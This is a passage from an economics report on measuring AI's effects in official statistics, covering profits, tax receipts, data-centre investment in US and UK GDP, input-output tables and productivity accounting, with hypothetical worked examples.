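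A change in the mix of industries can also lower the labour share. If half of the economy pays out 70 per cent of its value added in wages and the other half 40 per cent, the overall labour share is 55 per cent. If the second half grows to 60 per cent of the economy, the overall share falls to 52 per cent, even though the share within each half is unchanged. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026), property and information contributed most to growth in the second quarter, while retail and transport shrank. Property and information pay out relatively little of their value added in wages, so this shift lowered the national share, but the release does not show by how much.

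Total US corporate profits are rising fast. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) first publishes them with its second GDP estimate, about eight weeks after the quarter ends. Its *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports an increase of $206 billion in the third quarter, after an increase of $384 billion in the second, which BEA had first estimated at about $401 billion. EconoTimes' *Corporate Earnings Rise to 13.37% of U.S. GDP* (2026) gives earnings of $4.42 trillion, up 23 per cent in a year. BEA's figures imply pre-tax profits of roughly $5 trillion, so the EconoTimes figure is probably after tax.

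These profits include what US companies earn abroad, so dividing them by GDP slightly misrepresents the American economy. For example, an American AI firm that took over work from clerks in Europe could raise the US profit share without replacing any American workers. *U.S. GDP Growth in Q2 Unrevised in Second Estimate; Corporate Profits Surged* (Batten, 2026), from the data company Haver Analytics, reports that domestic profits rose by 9.9 per cent in the second quarter and foreign profits by 3.5 per cent.

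### Why tax receipts can fall while AI profits grow

Tax receipts exaggerated the dot-com boom because share prices soared. Because companies that invest heavily pay little tax at first, corporate tax receipts could now make a boom hard to see.

The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the 2025 US tax law, lets a company deduct the full cost of equipment such as servers in the year it starts using them. Under the previous rules, it could have deducted 40 per cent at once for equipment put into use in 2025, and that share would have fallen in later years. The law also lets companies immediately deduct the cost of research done in the United States, which they had been required to spread over five years since 2022. If a company's deductions exceed its income, it can carry the loss forward indefinitely and use it to cancel up to 80 per cent of its taxable income in a later year.

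A hypothetical AI company grows quickly and buys servers in its first two years:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 100 | 160 | 220 |
| Running costs | 30 | 50 | 70 |
| Research | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Servers bought | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Profit, with research and servers spread over five years | 46 | 62 | 98 |
| Income for tax, before past losses | −50 | −10 | 130 |
| Past losses used | 0 | 0 | 60 |
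| Tax at 21 per cent | 0 | 0 | 14.7 |

The company earns 206 over three years. Tax at 21 per cent would be 43.3, but it pays 14.7. The other 28.6 falls due later, when it has no deductions left for these servers and this research. If it keeps buying more servers each year, it can keep postponing the bill. BEA's measure of profits avoids this distortion because it replaces the depreciation that companies claim for tax with an estimate of how fast their assets actually lose value.

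Federal corporate tax receipts fell from about $530 billion in fiscal 2024 to about $452 billion in fiscal 2025, although profits did not fall nearly as much. The new deductions explain part of the drop. Receipts in 2024 were also unusually high because the IRS had let companies in disaster areas, including most of California, postpone payments from 2023.

The Treasury publishes total receipts within about two weeks of the end of each month, but they do not show which industries paid. That detail comes from company tax returns, and the IRS usually publishes its statistics on them two to three years after the tax year. A company that buys servers in January 2026 can file its return as late as October 2027, so the purchase may not appear in these statistics until 2028 or 2029. Until the returns arrive, BEA estimates profits from surveys and companies' financial reports.

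### Models of AI's effect on tax revenue

Governments usually tax wages more heavily than profits, so a shift from wages to profits reduces revenue as a share of GDP. Bastani and colleagues estimate the effect for the EU, where taxes take 37 per cent of labour income and 19.6 per cent of capital income. In their main scenario, machines take over 5 per cent of private-sector tasks and 2.5 per cent of tasks in public services such as health and education. Each automated task initially costs 20 per cent less. Output grows by 12 per cent, wages by 2.8 per cent and capital income by 23 per cent.

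Revenue from taxes on wages and capital grows by about 9 per cent, more slowly than the economy. The tax rate on wages is 17.4 points higher than the rate on capital, so the fall of about 4.5 points in the labour share reduces revenue by 0.79 per cent of value added. Public services also become slightly more expensive relative to other goods, because they employ many people whose wages have risen. Together, these two effects raise the annual budget deficit by 0.87 per cent of value added.

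The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Effect on the deficit, as a share of value added |
|---|---|
| None: public services grow with demand | +0.87 points |
| Government keeps public services at their old volume | −1.54 points |
| Foreigners own all the new capital and pay tax in their own countries | +2.9 points |
| Foreigners own all the new capital and pay tax where firms use it | +0.8 points |

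The foreign-ownership cases matter most for countries that buy AI from American companies. The model holds pensions and other cash benefits constant as a share of the economy. If they rose only with prices or wages, they would shrink by 1.5 to 2 per cent of value added, which would more than cancel the main result. The model assumes full employment and leaves out the cost of supporting people who lose their jobs, which would raise the deficit. It applies the average 2023 tax rate on capital. Where companies can write off AI equipment at once, as in the United States, the early loss of revenue would probably be larger.

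Other recent models address how governments should respond. According to Bastani and colleagues, Kleven and Zidar (2026) find that automation calls for more progressive taxes on wages. Faivre and Cen list the options Korinek and Lockwood consider for an economy in which income shifts towards capital, including taxes on consumption, computing power and the tokens (units of text) that AI models process.

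Even a real shift of work from people to machines would be hard to detect in tax receipts. In the EU model, moving one per cent of all tasks to machines reduces tax revenue by about 0.17 per cent of value added. American corporate tax receipts fell by about 0.25 per cent of GDP in fiscal 2025, and much of that fall came from a new law and postponed payments.

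## Data centre spending in US and UK GDP

Data centre construction shows up in official statistics much sooner than AI's effects on jobs, profits or tax. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, puts American spending on data centres, computers and communication equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 per cent of GDP. That is more than the telecoms and fibre boom of the late 1990s reached. GDP has risen by much less than this spending, because the United States imports most of the equipment.

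### Which lines of GDP hold the boom

GDP has no line for AI. The spending falls under several headings, and nearly all of them contain other things too.

| Part of the boom | Where US GDP counts it | What else the line contains |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre buildings | Investment in structures | Offices, factories, shops |
| Servers and AI chips | Investment in computers | Ordinary office computers |
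| Networking | Investment in communication equipment | Mobile phone and broadcasting equipment |
| AI software | Investment in software | All other business software |
| Training a new model | Investment in research and development | All other research |
| A household's chatbot subscription | Consumer spending | Other services |
| A foreign firm's use of an American data centre | Exports of services | Other computer services |

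The Census Bureau publishes a monthly figure for data centre construction, but the equipment inside costs far more than the building. To separate AI servers from office computers, economists often extend the pre-2023 spending trend and count everything above it as AI. In a Federal Reserve Board note, *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) warn that this method becomes less reliable each year because other trends affect the same spending figures. Company accounts are also an imperfect measure of AI spending. Servers and networking make up only about a third of the property and equipment of Amazon, the largest spender, and companies that lease data centres leave much of the cost out of their reported capital spending.

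### Why an imported chip adds nothing at first

GDP measures what a country produces, so statisticians subtract imports that they have already counted as investment or consumption. In this hypothetical case a firm imports a chip for 100, and domestic suppliers do everything else:

| Step | Investment | Consumption | Imports | Change in GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm imports the chip | +100 | – | 100 | 0 |
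| Builders put up its share of the data centre | +20 | – | – | +20 |
| Engineers install it | +5 | – | – | +5 |
| Households buy services that run on it | – | +60 a year | – | +60 a year |

If domestic firms buy the services instead, the 60 is an intermediate input. GDP then rises only if those firms produce more or the workers they no longer need find productive work elsewhere.

GDP accounts subtract imported AI equipment as an import but also add it as investment. In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn finds that investment in computers and software added about as much to US growth in the third quarter of 2026 as imports of computers and semiconductors subtracted. Newspapers often mistake the subtraction of imports for harm. An article in the Russian business daily Коммерсантъ (2026), *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем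 квартале снизил рост ВВП США*, argues that AI spending is holding back American growth because imports of AI equipment "took" about 1.5 percentage points from it that quarter.

Even this near-zero result may understate AI's contribution. Some of the imported computers went to households, so the offsetting entry is in consumption. Firms may have stored others ahead of a 15 per cent tariff on some semiconductor materials due on 4 December. Suppose a firm imports chips for 100 in September and installs them in November. Inventories rise by 100 in the third quarter, which offsets the imports, so GDP does not change. An estimate that subtracts the imports but counts only installed equipment would show a loss of 100 in the third quarter and a gain of 100 in the fourth. Something similar probably happened in early 2025, when computer imports grew at an annual rate of 236 per cent and computer investment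 at 104 per cent.

### From 92 per cent of growth to almost none

Estimates of how much AI investment contributed to US growth vary widely, mostly because they count different things. Suppose that in one year GDP grows by 250, while spending on computers grows by 100, on data centre buildings by 20 and on software by 60. Furman assumes that imports make up about 90 per cent of spending on computers and 10 per cent of spending on construction. The table also counts all the software as domestic.

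| What the estimate counts | Contribution to growth | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| All the investment | 180 | 72% |
| All the investment, less imports | 88 | 35% |
| Computers and buildings only, less imports | 28 | 11% |
| The same, less 20 of other building that the boom displaced | 8 | 3% |

Published estimates vary in much the same way. Furman calculated in 2025, without deducting imports, that investment in information processing equipment and software accounted for 92 per cent of US GDP growth in the first half of that year. The share was so high partly because growth was weak. GDP shrank at an annual rate of 0.6 per cent in the first quarter and grew at 3.8 per cent in the second.

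*Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, St. Louis Fed, 2026) measures how much investment in hardware, software, research and data centres contributed to US GDP growth. Gizmodo reports the result as 39 per cent of growth in the third quarter of 2025. That looks too high for a single quarter. By the Bank of Italy's figures, equipment and software added 1.3 points to the growth of private fixed investment that quarter, which is roughly 0.25 points of GDP growth, out of a total of 4.3 per cent. The 39 per cent figure fits the first nine months of 2025 much better.

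*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, a Bank of Italy paper by Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), estimates the contribution to US GDP growth after subtracting technology imports. The subtraction lowers the figure for the first quarter of 2025 from more than 1 percentage point to almost 0.3. The contribution was 0.6 points in the second quarter and 0.2 in the third. The paper puts the average at about 20 per cent of growth, though the rounded quarterly figures imply nearer 15. Jan Hatzius, chief economist of Goldman Sachs, called the contribution for 2025 "basically zero".

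In *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, written for the bank ING, Knightley (2026) shows that AI's share of US growth in the year to the second quarter of 2026 depends on how it is defined. All information processing equipment, software and data centre construction supplied 50 per cent of growth. The share was 44 per cent without items such as photocopiers and medical instruments, and 36 per cent after deducting net imports of computers and semiconductors. Knightley prefers the last figure, but lowers it to about a third because some of the spending is unrelated to AI.

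Soto and colleagues deducted only part of computer imports, because some go to consumers. They set that part equal to the share of capital goods in all imports of capital and consumer goods. If servers make up most of the increase in computer imports, this deducts too little. Their estimate also leaves out imported cooling, electrical and networking equipment. Computer hardware is only about half of AI-related imports, according to research by Michael Waugh of the Minneapolis Fed, cited in Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). For the first quarter of 2026, Soto and colleagues' method gives a contribution to growth of 0.63 percentage points, as Econbrowser's *AI Capex and Accounting for US GDP Growth* (2026) reports. This was 39 per cent of growth when the official figure was 1.6 per cent, and would be 30 per cent of the later figure of 2.1 per cent.

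All these calculations assume that the rest of the economy would have been the same without the boom. Furman instead simulates the economy with and without it in the Federal Reserve's main macroeconomic model. He leaves out software and counts only spending above the 2015–22 trend. This extra spending reached 1.3 per cent of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. About three quarters of it went on imports, and in the model the extra demand raises interest rates, which reduces other investment. As a result, GDP ends up only about 0.3 per cent higher than it would have been. That is about 0.13 percentage points a year over the little more than two years since the surge began, or roughly a twentieth of normal growth.

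The construction figures give some support to the idea that data centres are displacing other building. Over the past year, spending on non-residential construction other than data centres and power fell by 13 per cent after inflation. In *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, Baker (2026) also mentions reports of businesses that cannot find construction workers. But factory building fell most, and it was also coming down from a peak created by government subsidies for chip plants, so data centres do not explain the whole decline.

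The most defensible range for AI investment's share of recent growth is therefore from about a twentieth to about a third. Most of the remaining disagreement is about software, because recorded software investment is about three times as large as investment in computers and nobody can tell how much of its growth is due to AI. Furman also finds that rising share prices, which make shareholders spend more, have added about as much to GDP as building the data centres has. GDP counts this extra spending as ordinary consumer spending.

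Official figures may also miss some American income from AI. Suppose an American company designs a chip, pays a factory in Taiwan 20 to make it and sells it for 70 to a server maker in Mexico, which ships the finished server to the United States for 100. The company earns 50 from the design, which US exports should include. If exports omit it, the server appears to add nothing to GDP, a possible error that Carpinelli and colleagues identify. Fortune (2025) reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI had added $160 billion to the US economy since 2022, of which official GDP included only $45 billion, a difference of about 0.2 percentage points of growth a year.

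GDI, the income measure, should include the designer's profit, so it ought to grow faster than GDP, the spending measure, if GDP is missing exports. In the third quarter of 2026 GDI grew by 4.4 per cent and GDP by 4.3, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis. This comparison can't show whether exports are missing, because ordinary errors in either figure are several times larger than that profit.

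### The Federal Reserve's assessments in 2026

*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a November 2026 review of the wider evidence by Federal Reserve staff, concludes that data centre investment has climbed sharply, while effects on jobs and productivity are still small. The staff did most of the analysis in June, so it does not cover the fast growth of the third quarter.

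A Chinese news report, 金融界's *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026), gives the review's figures. Companies announced plans for more than $1 trillion of new data centres in 2025, up from almost $300 billion in 2024. Under a middle scenario, spending will pass $880 billion a year by the end of 2027, with about half going to imports. Furman's import share is higher, perhaps because he looks only at the recent surge, in which computers make up a larger share of spending. His current total of $840 billion includes ordinary office computers and telephone equipment, so it is not comparable with the Fed's projection.

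The boom has pushed up some prices, including those of memory chips, data storage and circuit boards. Consumer prices for a group of goods that includes computers and software rose by nearly 8 per cent in the year to March 2026, after falling by about 3 per cent a year for three years. Carollo and colleagues think software companies may also be charging customers for new AI features. The effect on overall inflation is noticeable but limited. Baker reports that prices of computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1 per cent in the third quarter. Part of the extra spending on computers therefore reflects higher prices, unlike in the 1990s.

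American productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but Carollo and colleagues find that most of the change began before generative AI spread. The San Francisco Fed's data are consistent with this. *Can AI Optimism Raise Inflation?* reports that total factor productivity has grown by 1.11 per cent a year since ChatGPT came out, below its long-run average of 1.23, and by only 0.32 per cent over the four quarters to the end of 2025. Soto and colleagues find that productivity grows faster in the industries most exposed to AI, such as finance and information, but this was already true before generative AI spread, and the gap has not clearly widened.

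Economists at the Kansas City Fed find a larger pickup in productivity growth since 2022 than before the pandemic. It comes from a small group of industries, while those producing nearly two thirds of value added made no net contribution. A few early adopters could produce this pattern, but so could a few industries that did well for other reasons. Low total factor productivity does not prove that AI is failing, since the J-curve predicts it while firms are still reorganising. Soto and colleagues describe an economy in a "buildout phase", with no broad displacement of workers so far.

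### Where British statistics put a data centre

According to Bruce's Reuters report, *AI boom is starting to show in UK economy's performance*, Britain's economy grew by 0.4 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, and the information and communication sector contributed almost half of that growth. Output of computer programming and consultancy, which includes AI companies, rose by 3.7 per cent, after rising by 3.8 per cent in the previous quarter. Spending on plant and machinery reached £22.1 billion, just below the record that tax breaks produced in early 2022. The Office for National Statistics attributed the strong spending to computer hardware, but also to government purchases of weapons systems.

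The investment figures cannot show how much of this went into data centres. In August 2026 ONS explained why it cannot separate data centres out, and listed where each part of one appears in its statistics. The building counts as "private industrial new work", along with factories and warehouses. Servers are recorded under information and communications equipment, standalone racks and back-up generators under other machinery, and AI models under software, while electricity counts as an intermediate input.

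The industry figures are no clearer, because ONS classifies a business by its main activity. If a property company owns a data centre, the investment appears under real estate. One company may own the building while its tenants own the servers, so investment in a single site can be spread over several industries. A bank that builds a data centre for its own use sells no data centre services, and the benefit appears as lower costs in banking. ONS says its new industrial classification, which it will not use in the national accounts before 2031, won't solve this.

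Construction output and investment can also differ for a few quarters, because construction output includes work when builders do it, while investment includes payments when the owner makes them. The ONS has no source of data on companies' planned spending, which is the earliest indicator in the United States.

Private forecasts and energy data suggest that the British data centre boom is much smaller than the American one. Construction analysts at Barbour ABI expected about £25 billion of investment over five years, or roughly 0.2 per cent of GDP a year. The government counted 239 data centres serving outside customers in 2024, up from 221 in 2020, and their electricity use rose by 41 per cent to about 2 per cent of Great Britain's grid electricity. British growth in the second quarter therefore probably came more from selling computer services than from building data centres, though these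 figures do not show what share of those services involved AI.

Changes in definition can also make investment appear to surge. In 2026 ONS widened its measure of digital infrastructure to include data centre buildings, hardware and network software, which raised the 2025 figure from £3.6 billion to £11.2 billion. Almost none of the difference is new investment, according to The Next Web's *UK digital infrastructure investment hit £11.2bn in 2025*. The new definition does not affect GDP.

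### A forecast in concrete

Investment figures are among the earliest and clearest official records of the AI boom. BEA published its first estimate for the third quarter of 2026 on 29 October, four weeks after the quarter ended. It showed investment in computers growing at an annual rate of 37.4 per cent and in software at 9.6 per cent (Rainey, 2026, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*).

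Total growth is less certain at that stage. BEA raised its second-quarter growth estimate from 1.5 per cent, published in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026), to 2.2 per cent, and its third-quarter estimate from 3.4 to 4.3 per cent. Both revisions were larger than the 0.63 percentage points that Soto and colleagues' method attributes to AI in the first quarter.

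A company builds a data centre because it expects customers, so the spending reflects its managers' beliefs about future demand, which may be wrong. As evidence that customers exist, Carpinelli and colleagues report that new data centres run at close to full capacity and that revenue at the three largest cloud companies, which rent out computing, was growing by more than 20 per cent a year. A rack of 72 AI chips cost about $4.5 million to install, including its share of the building, and about $0.2 million a year to run. It rented for between $6.6 million and $10.1 million a year, so at those prices it would pay for itself within a year, although large customers negotiate discounts.

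However, some of those customers are AI companies training their next model. National accounts treat that work as research, which is also investment in the hope of later sales. A data centre can therefore be full and profitable for its owner before anyone outside the AI industry has become more productive.

A fall in data centre construction would be just as hard to interpret. Companies might have lost faith in AI or already have enough capacity. They might also lack electricity, since delivery times for some gas turbines have lengthened from two years to more than five.

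### Gross and net output

GDP is a gross measure because it includes depreciation, which net domestic product leaves out. The difference matters for AI because servers lose their value quickly. In the hypothetical country below, firms import new servers for 100 every year. Every 100 of servers provides services worth 60 a year to households, starting the year after purchase. Once the country has a full set of servers, the annual figures are:

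| Servers last | Added to GDP | Depreciation | Added to net domestic product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 240 | 100 | 140 |
| 3 years | 180 | 100 | 80 |
| 2 years | 120 | 100 | 20 |

With two-year servers, GDP is 120 higher, but the country has to spend 100 of that on replacements to keep the same stock of servers. For this reason, Carpinelli and colleagues expect AI's long-run effect on net income to be much smaller than its effect on gross income. They think some worries about short lifetimes are overstated, because the equipment pays for itself quickly and firms can move older chips to less demanding work. But if demand for computing is permanently higher, firms must keep buying replacements.

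Net figures also depend on how long statisticians assume servers last. ONS applies its existing assumptions for computer hardware to data centre servers. Suppose an agency assumes that servers last four years when they last two. In the third year of the boom, it would record depreciation of 50 instead of 100, and net output of 70 instead of 20. The error would disappear by the fifth year if purchases stayed at 100 a year, but it would persist if they kept growing, as they have in the United States.

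## Input-output tables and AI use by industry

Data centre spending shows who is building AI capacity, but not which industries use it. Input-output tables should eventually show that, because they list what each industry buys from every other. But American tables have no separate row for AI, and the most detailed ones take almost six years to appear.

### A three-industry table

The hypothetical economy below has AI suppliers, law firms and factories. Each row lists an industry's sales by customer, and each column lists an industry's purchases. For simplicity, AI suppliers buy nothing from the other two. Arrows mark figures that change when law firms and factories adopt AI.

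| Seller | AI suppliers buy | Law firms buy | Factories buy | Households buy | Total sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI suppliers | 0 | 2 → 10 | 2 → 6 | 0 | 4 → 16 |
| Law firms | 0 | 0 | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Factories | 0 | 8 | 0 | 192 | 200 |
| Value added | 4 → 16 | 90 → 82 | 178 → 174 | – | – |

If profit counts as a cost, AI rises from 2 to 10 per cent of law firms' costs and from 1 to 3 per cent of factories' costs. The table shows this change even though GDP stays at 272.

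Factories also use AI indirectly, through the law firms they hire. Of the 20 that factories pay for legal work, the law firms now pay 2 to AI suppliers, which brings AI's share of factories' costs to about 4 per cent. BEA publishes figures for direct use alone as direct requirements, and figures that include indirect use as total requirements.

### Six years for the detailed tables

BEA builds its detailed input-output tables from the economic census, which is held every five years. It published the tables for 2017 on 28 September 2023 (BEA, 2023). The Census Bureau's *2022 Economic Census Release Schedule* lists some industry statistics for release as late as April 2026. If BEA keeps to its five-year cycle, it would publish the tables for 2022 in 2028, and they would describe a year in which ChatGPT was available for one month. The next census covers 2027, and if its tables take as long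 as those for 2017 did, they would appear in 2033.

BEA also updates a less detailed set of tables every September, using more limited data. For the September 2026 update, the newest Census survey and company tax data covered 2023, according to BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026). BEA has to extrapolate from those data for later years.

Extrapolation can hide changes in who buys what. Suppose software companies sold 30 to law firms and 70 to factories in 2017. By 2025 their sales have doubled to 200, and all the growth came from law firms. A statistician who knows the new total but not the customers would probably keep the old proportions and record 60 for law firms and 140 for factories, when the true figures are 130 and 70.

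Highfill and Samuels (2026) explain in *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices* that BEA also assumes all industries pay the same price for each product. For a category as broad as software, this means assuming that every industry buys the same mix of AI and other programs. Suppose law firms and factories each spend 10 on software, and AI makes up 40 per cent of the law firms' software and none of the factories'. If the price of AI halves and other prices stay the same, the price of software falls by 10 per cent on average but by 20 per cent for law firms. If both industries spend 10 again, BEA would record a volume of 11.1 for each, although the law firms received 12.5 and the factories 10. BEA would therefore understate the law firms' inputs and overstate their productivity.

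### AI inside other categories

BEA's tables draw on thousands of product categories, but how detailed they are varies with the available data. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2025), in *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence*, note that BEA tracks three kinds of powered saw blade for woodworking but has a single category for engineering services. No category contains only AI. AI chips fall under semiconductors, AI applications under software, and AI that customers use over the internet under computer and data services.

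In one example, a software company pays $25 for three months' use of an AI code generator and sells a custom program for $100. The company's value added is $75 and the AI supplier's is $25. A table with a row for code generators would show the purchase, but the actual input-output table combines it with purchases of other software or computer services. If the tool also makes the programmers more productive, the gain goes into the software company's profit, and nobody can separate it from the rest of that profit.

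When a company builds its own AI, there is no purchase for input-output tables to record. If a telecoms company spends $50 on AI research and $50 on turning it into a customer service system, BEA records $100 of investment by the telecoms industry. AI included free in search engines, coding platforms or office software is also largely missing from the tables, according to Coyle and Poquiz. Statisticians could in principle record the new features as a quality improvement, but the tables would still not show AI passing from one industry to another.

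These gaps could hide most of an industry's AI use. Suppose the law firms in the three-industry example use AI worth 10, but build 5 of that themselves and get 3 free with their office software. The table would show AI as 2 per cent of their costs, the same as before they adopted it.

### Hulten's theorem

Economists can estimate how much an industry's productivity gain adds to the whole economy without knowing who the industry's customers are. Under a theorem Charles Hulten published in 1978, the economy's total factor productivity rises by the industry's gain multiplied by its sales as a share of GDP.

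The law firms in the example have sales of 100. If they become 1 per cent more productive, they can do the same work with 1 per cent less of everything they use, including staff, AI and office supplies. This frees resources worth 1, which can produce something else, so GDP, which is 272, rises by 1, or 0.37 per cent. Using the law firms' value added instead of their sales would leave out the savings on the things they buy.

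BEA and the Bureau of Labor Statistics use this method in a joint account of growth by industry. BEA (2026) reports that makers of computers and electronics accounted for over a quarter of US growth in total factor productivity between 1997 and 2024, although they produced only about 1.5 per cent of value added.

No official table gives the sales of AI suppliers, so this calculation assumes a round figure of $100 billion a year for American suppliers. That is about 0.3 per cent of US GDP (roughly $33 trillion). If these suppliers became 20 per cent more productive, total productivity would rise by 0.06 per cent.

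Korinek and McKelvey's estimate that the quality-adjusted price of AI falls by 94 per cent a year implies a much larger gain. A dollar would buy almost 17 times as much AI after a year. Multiplying that gain by 0.3 per cent gives a rise in total productivity of nearly 5 per cent, which is far too high, because the theorem is exact only for small changes. Buyers value the seventeenth unit of AI much less than the first, and AI's share of GDP changes as the price falls. A better estimate applies the theorem in many small steps and updates the share each time. The result depends on how buyers respond:

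| Buyers' response to the lower price | AI sales afterwards, share of GDP | Rise in total productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the same amount of AI | 0.02% | 0.3% |
| Spend the same amount of money | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Spend three times as much | 0.9% | 1.5% |

Total factor productivity grew by 0.65 per cent a year between 1997 and 2024, so even the middle case would be a large effect. Since BEA has no price index for AI, any part of the gain its figures captured would probably appear as higher productivity among buyers of AI.

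The theorem also fails if the freed resources stay idle, for example when dismissed workers don't find new jobs. It also requires prices to match costs. If an AI supplier has sales of 100 and costs of 50, a 1 per cent gain in productivity frees resources worth 0.5, half what the theorem predicts, unless the supplier cuts its price and sells more. Progress by foreign suppliers does not count towards American productivity, though American buyers benefit from it.

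Most of AI's benefit may come from the work its users do with it. Daron Acemoglu, who co-wrote the French robot study, therefore applied a version of the theorem to tasks, multiplying the share of work that AI would affect by the average saving on that work. Highfill and colleagues cite his 2024 estimate that AI would raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years. This method is sound for modest changes, but the result is no more reliable than the guess about how much work AI will affect. That guess has become harder to defend as AI has improved. Just over 21 per cent of American businesses used AI in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechInformed, compared with under 4 per cent in 2023.

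### Industries that use more AI

Economists at BEA have looked for AI's effects indirectly, by comparing industries that use more AI with industries that use less. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) uses Census Bureau surveys to measure AI use. The main survey samples about 230,000 businesses a year. The paper counts firms that had only tested AI as users. In 2022, 5.2 per cent of firms reported using AI and 24.6 per cent did not know whether they did.

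They ranked 19 sectors by the share of firms using AI in 2022 and called the top quarter AI-intensive. These were information, real estate and leasing, professional and technical services, company management, and education. The joint account divides the private economy into 61 industries, 11 of which belong to these sectors. For each industry, it splits output growth into contributions from labour, capital, purchased inputs and total factor productivity.

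| Average contribution to annual output growth, percentage points | AI-intensive, 1998–2021 | AI-intensive, 2022–23 | Others, 1998–2021 | Others, 2022–23 | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total factor productivity | 0.75 | 2.01 | 0.47 | −0.41 | +2.15 |
| Labour | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.94 | −0.76 |
| Purchased inputs | 1.26 | 1.63 | 0.13 | 2.14 | −1.65 |

The last column gives difference-in-differences estimates, like those in the Danish studies. All three are statistically significant, and Highfill and Samuels interpret them as a sign that AI raises productivity and saves labour and other inputs. They stress that the results are preliminary.

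The averages suggest an explanation other than AI. Labour's contribution rose slightly in the AI-intensive industries but much more in the others, which include hotels, restaurants and transport firms that were rehiring after the pandemic. About two fifths of the productivity effect also comes from a decline in the other industries. AI use was probably too rare to explain the rest. If adopters made up a fifth of sales in an AI-intensive industry, their productivity would have had to grow almost 11 percentage points a year faster to raise the whole industry's growth by 2.15 points.

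The productivity result also weakens when Highfill and Samuels rank sectors by AI use in 2018 instead of 2022. The estimate falls from 2.15 to 0.91 points and is no longer distinguishable from zero, while the labour estimate remains significant at −0.86. Both versions start the AI period in 2022, although BEA's summary describes the change as a different assumption about when AI became widespread. The only change to the AI-intensive group is that finance, with four industries, replaces education, with one. Finance is one of the sectors most exposed to AI, so it is hard to be confident in a link between AI and productivity that weakens so much when finance is included.

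In AI-intensive industries, employment of people under 25, relative to that of people aged 25 to 44, grew about 2 points a year faster than the earlier pattern would predict. The ADP payroll files show the opposite. The two findings may be compatible, because BEA's data stop in 2023 and cover everyone in an industry, including receptionists at software companies.

In their paper on prices, Highfill and Samuels found that AI-intensive industries raised their prices about 2 percentage points a year less than others, and the result held under the 2018 ranking. But this adds little independent evidence, because productivity growth in the account equals the growth of input prices minus the growth of output prices. The prices of energy and goods also rose sharply during the inflation of 2022 and 2023, and most AI-intensive industries sell neither.

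More recent data are inconclusive. Makridis, Highfill and Samuels, in *AI Utilization and Economic Performance*, used surveys from 2025 and early 2026, when AI use was much more common. They found that, within the same industry, output had grown faster since 2020 in states where workers reported more AI use. The pattern did not appear when they compared whole industries, and the growth period includes two years before ChatGPT was released. BEA found that productivity in nine of the 11 AI-intensive industries grew faster than the national average between 2021 and 2024, but national productivity growth was slightly slower than before, at 0.60 per cent a year, down from 0.66.

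### The information sector in 2026

The information sector includes publishing, broadcasting, telecoms and data processing. FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that the sector's output per worker rose by 13.7 per cent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, against 2.2 per cent in the whole economy, and suggests AI as a possible cause. But the sector's output per worker had already grown by an average of 7.7 per cent a year since 2010, against 1.2 per cent for the economy, so only about 6 percentage points of the rise are unusual.

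The data centre boom could produce a rise of that size without anyone using AI to work faster. Suppose a sector has 90 publishing workers who each produce 1 unit and 10 data centre workers who each produce 10, for a total of 190. If the data centres install more servers and raise their output by a quarter with the same staff, the sector's output rises to 215 and its output per worker rises by 13 per cent, with no change in publishing. BEA's joint account gives this explanation some support. The information sector's capital contributed 0.18 percentage points a year to US growth in 1997–2021 and 0.21 in 2021–24, while the contribution of its total factor productivity slipped from 0.12 to 0.11. The account ends in 2024, so it does not cover the rise itself.

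Longer working hours might also explain part of the rise, because the figure is output per worker, not per hour. The comparison with the whole economy is imperfect too, because the blog's count of the sector's workers comes from employers' payrolls, while its count of the economy's workers comes from a household survey.

Prices are another possible source of error. Soto and colleagues warn that falling prices can distort measured output in services, where statisticians often infer output from revenue. The British telecoms deflator distorted output in this way, and the measurement of American software prices is also unsettled. In its September 2026 update, BEA replaced the price index for consumer software with a combination of three indices, including one for web hosting.

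Even if the gain is real, it may come from selling AI rather than using it. The information sector includes companies that sell software and computing power to the rest of the economy, and their sales can grow much faster than their staff when demand rises sharply. In the late 1990s, too, productivity rose first among computer and chip makers.

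## Separate accounts for AI

GDP has no separate line for AI because national accounts sort production by industry and product, and AI falls under many of each. Carollo and colleagues find that companies that make AI models now account for a noticeable part of the US software industry's output, but official figures show only the industry's total.

Statistics agencies use satellite accounts to measure an activity that is spread across industries while staying consistent with GDP. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis has satellite accounts for areas including tourism, outdoor recreation, the marine economy and the digital economy. Highfill and colleagues report that the marine economy made up 1.8 per cent of US GDP in 2022 and the digital economy 10.0 per cent. These shares can't be added together because some products belong in several accounts. An AI account would overlap with the digital one,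 since both would include software.

The American and British agencies are both working on accounts for AI. Korinek and McKelvey have made their own estimate for the United States.

### What the 2025 rules change

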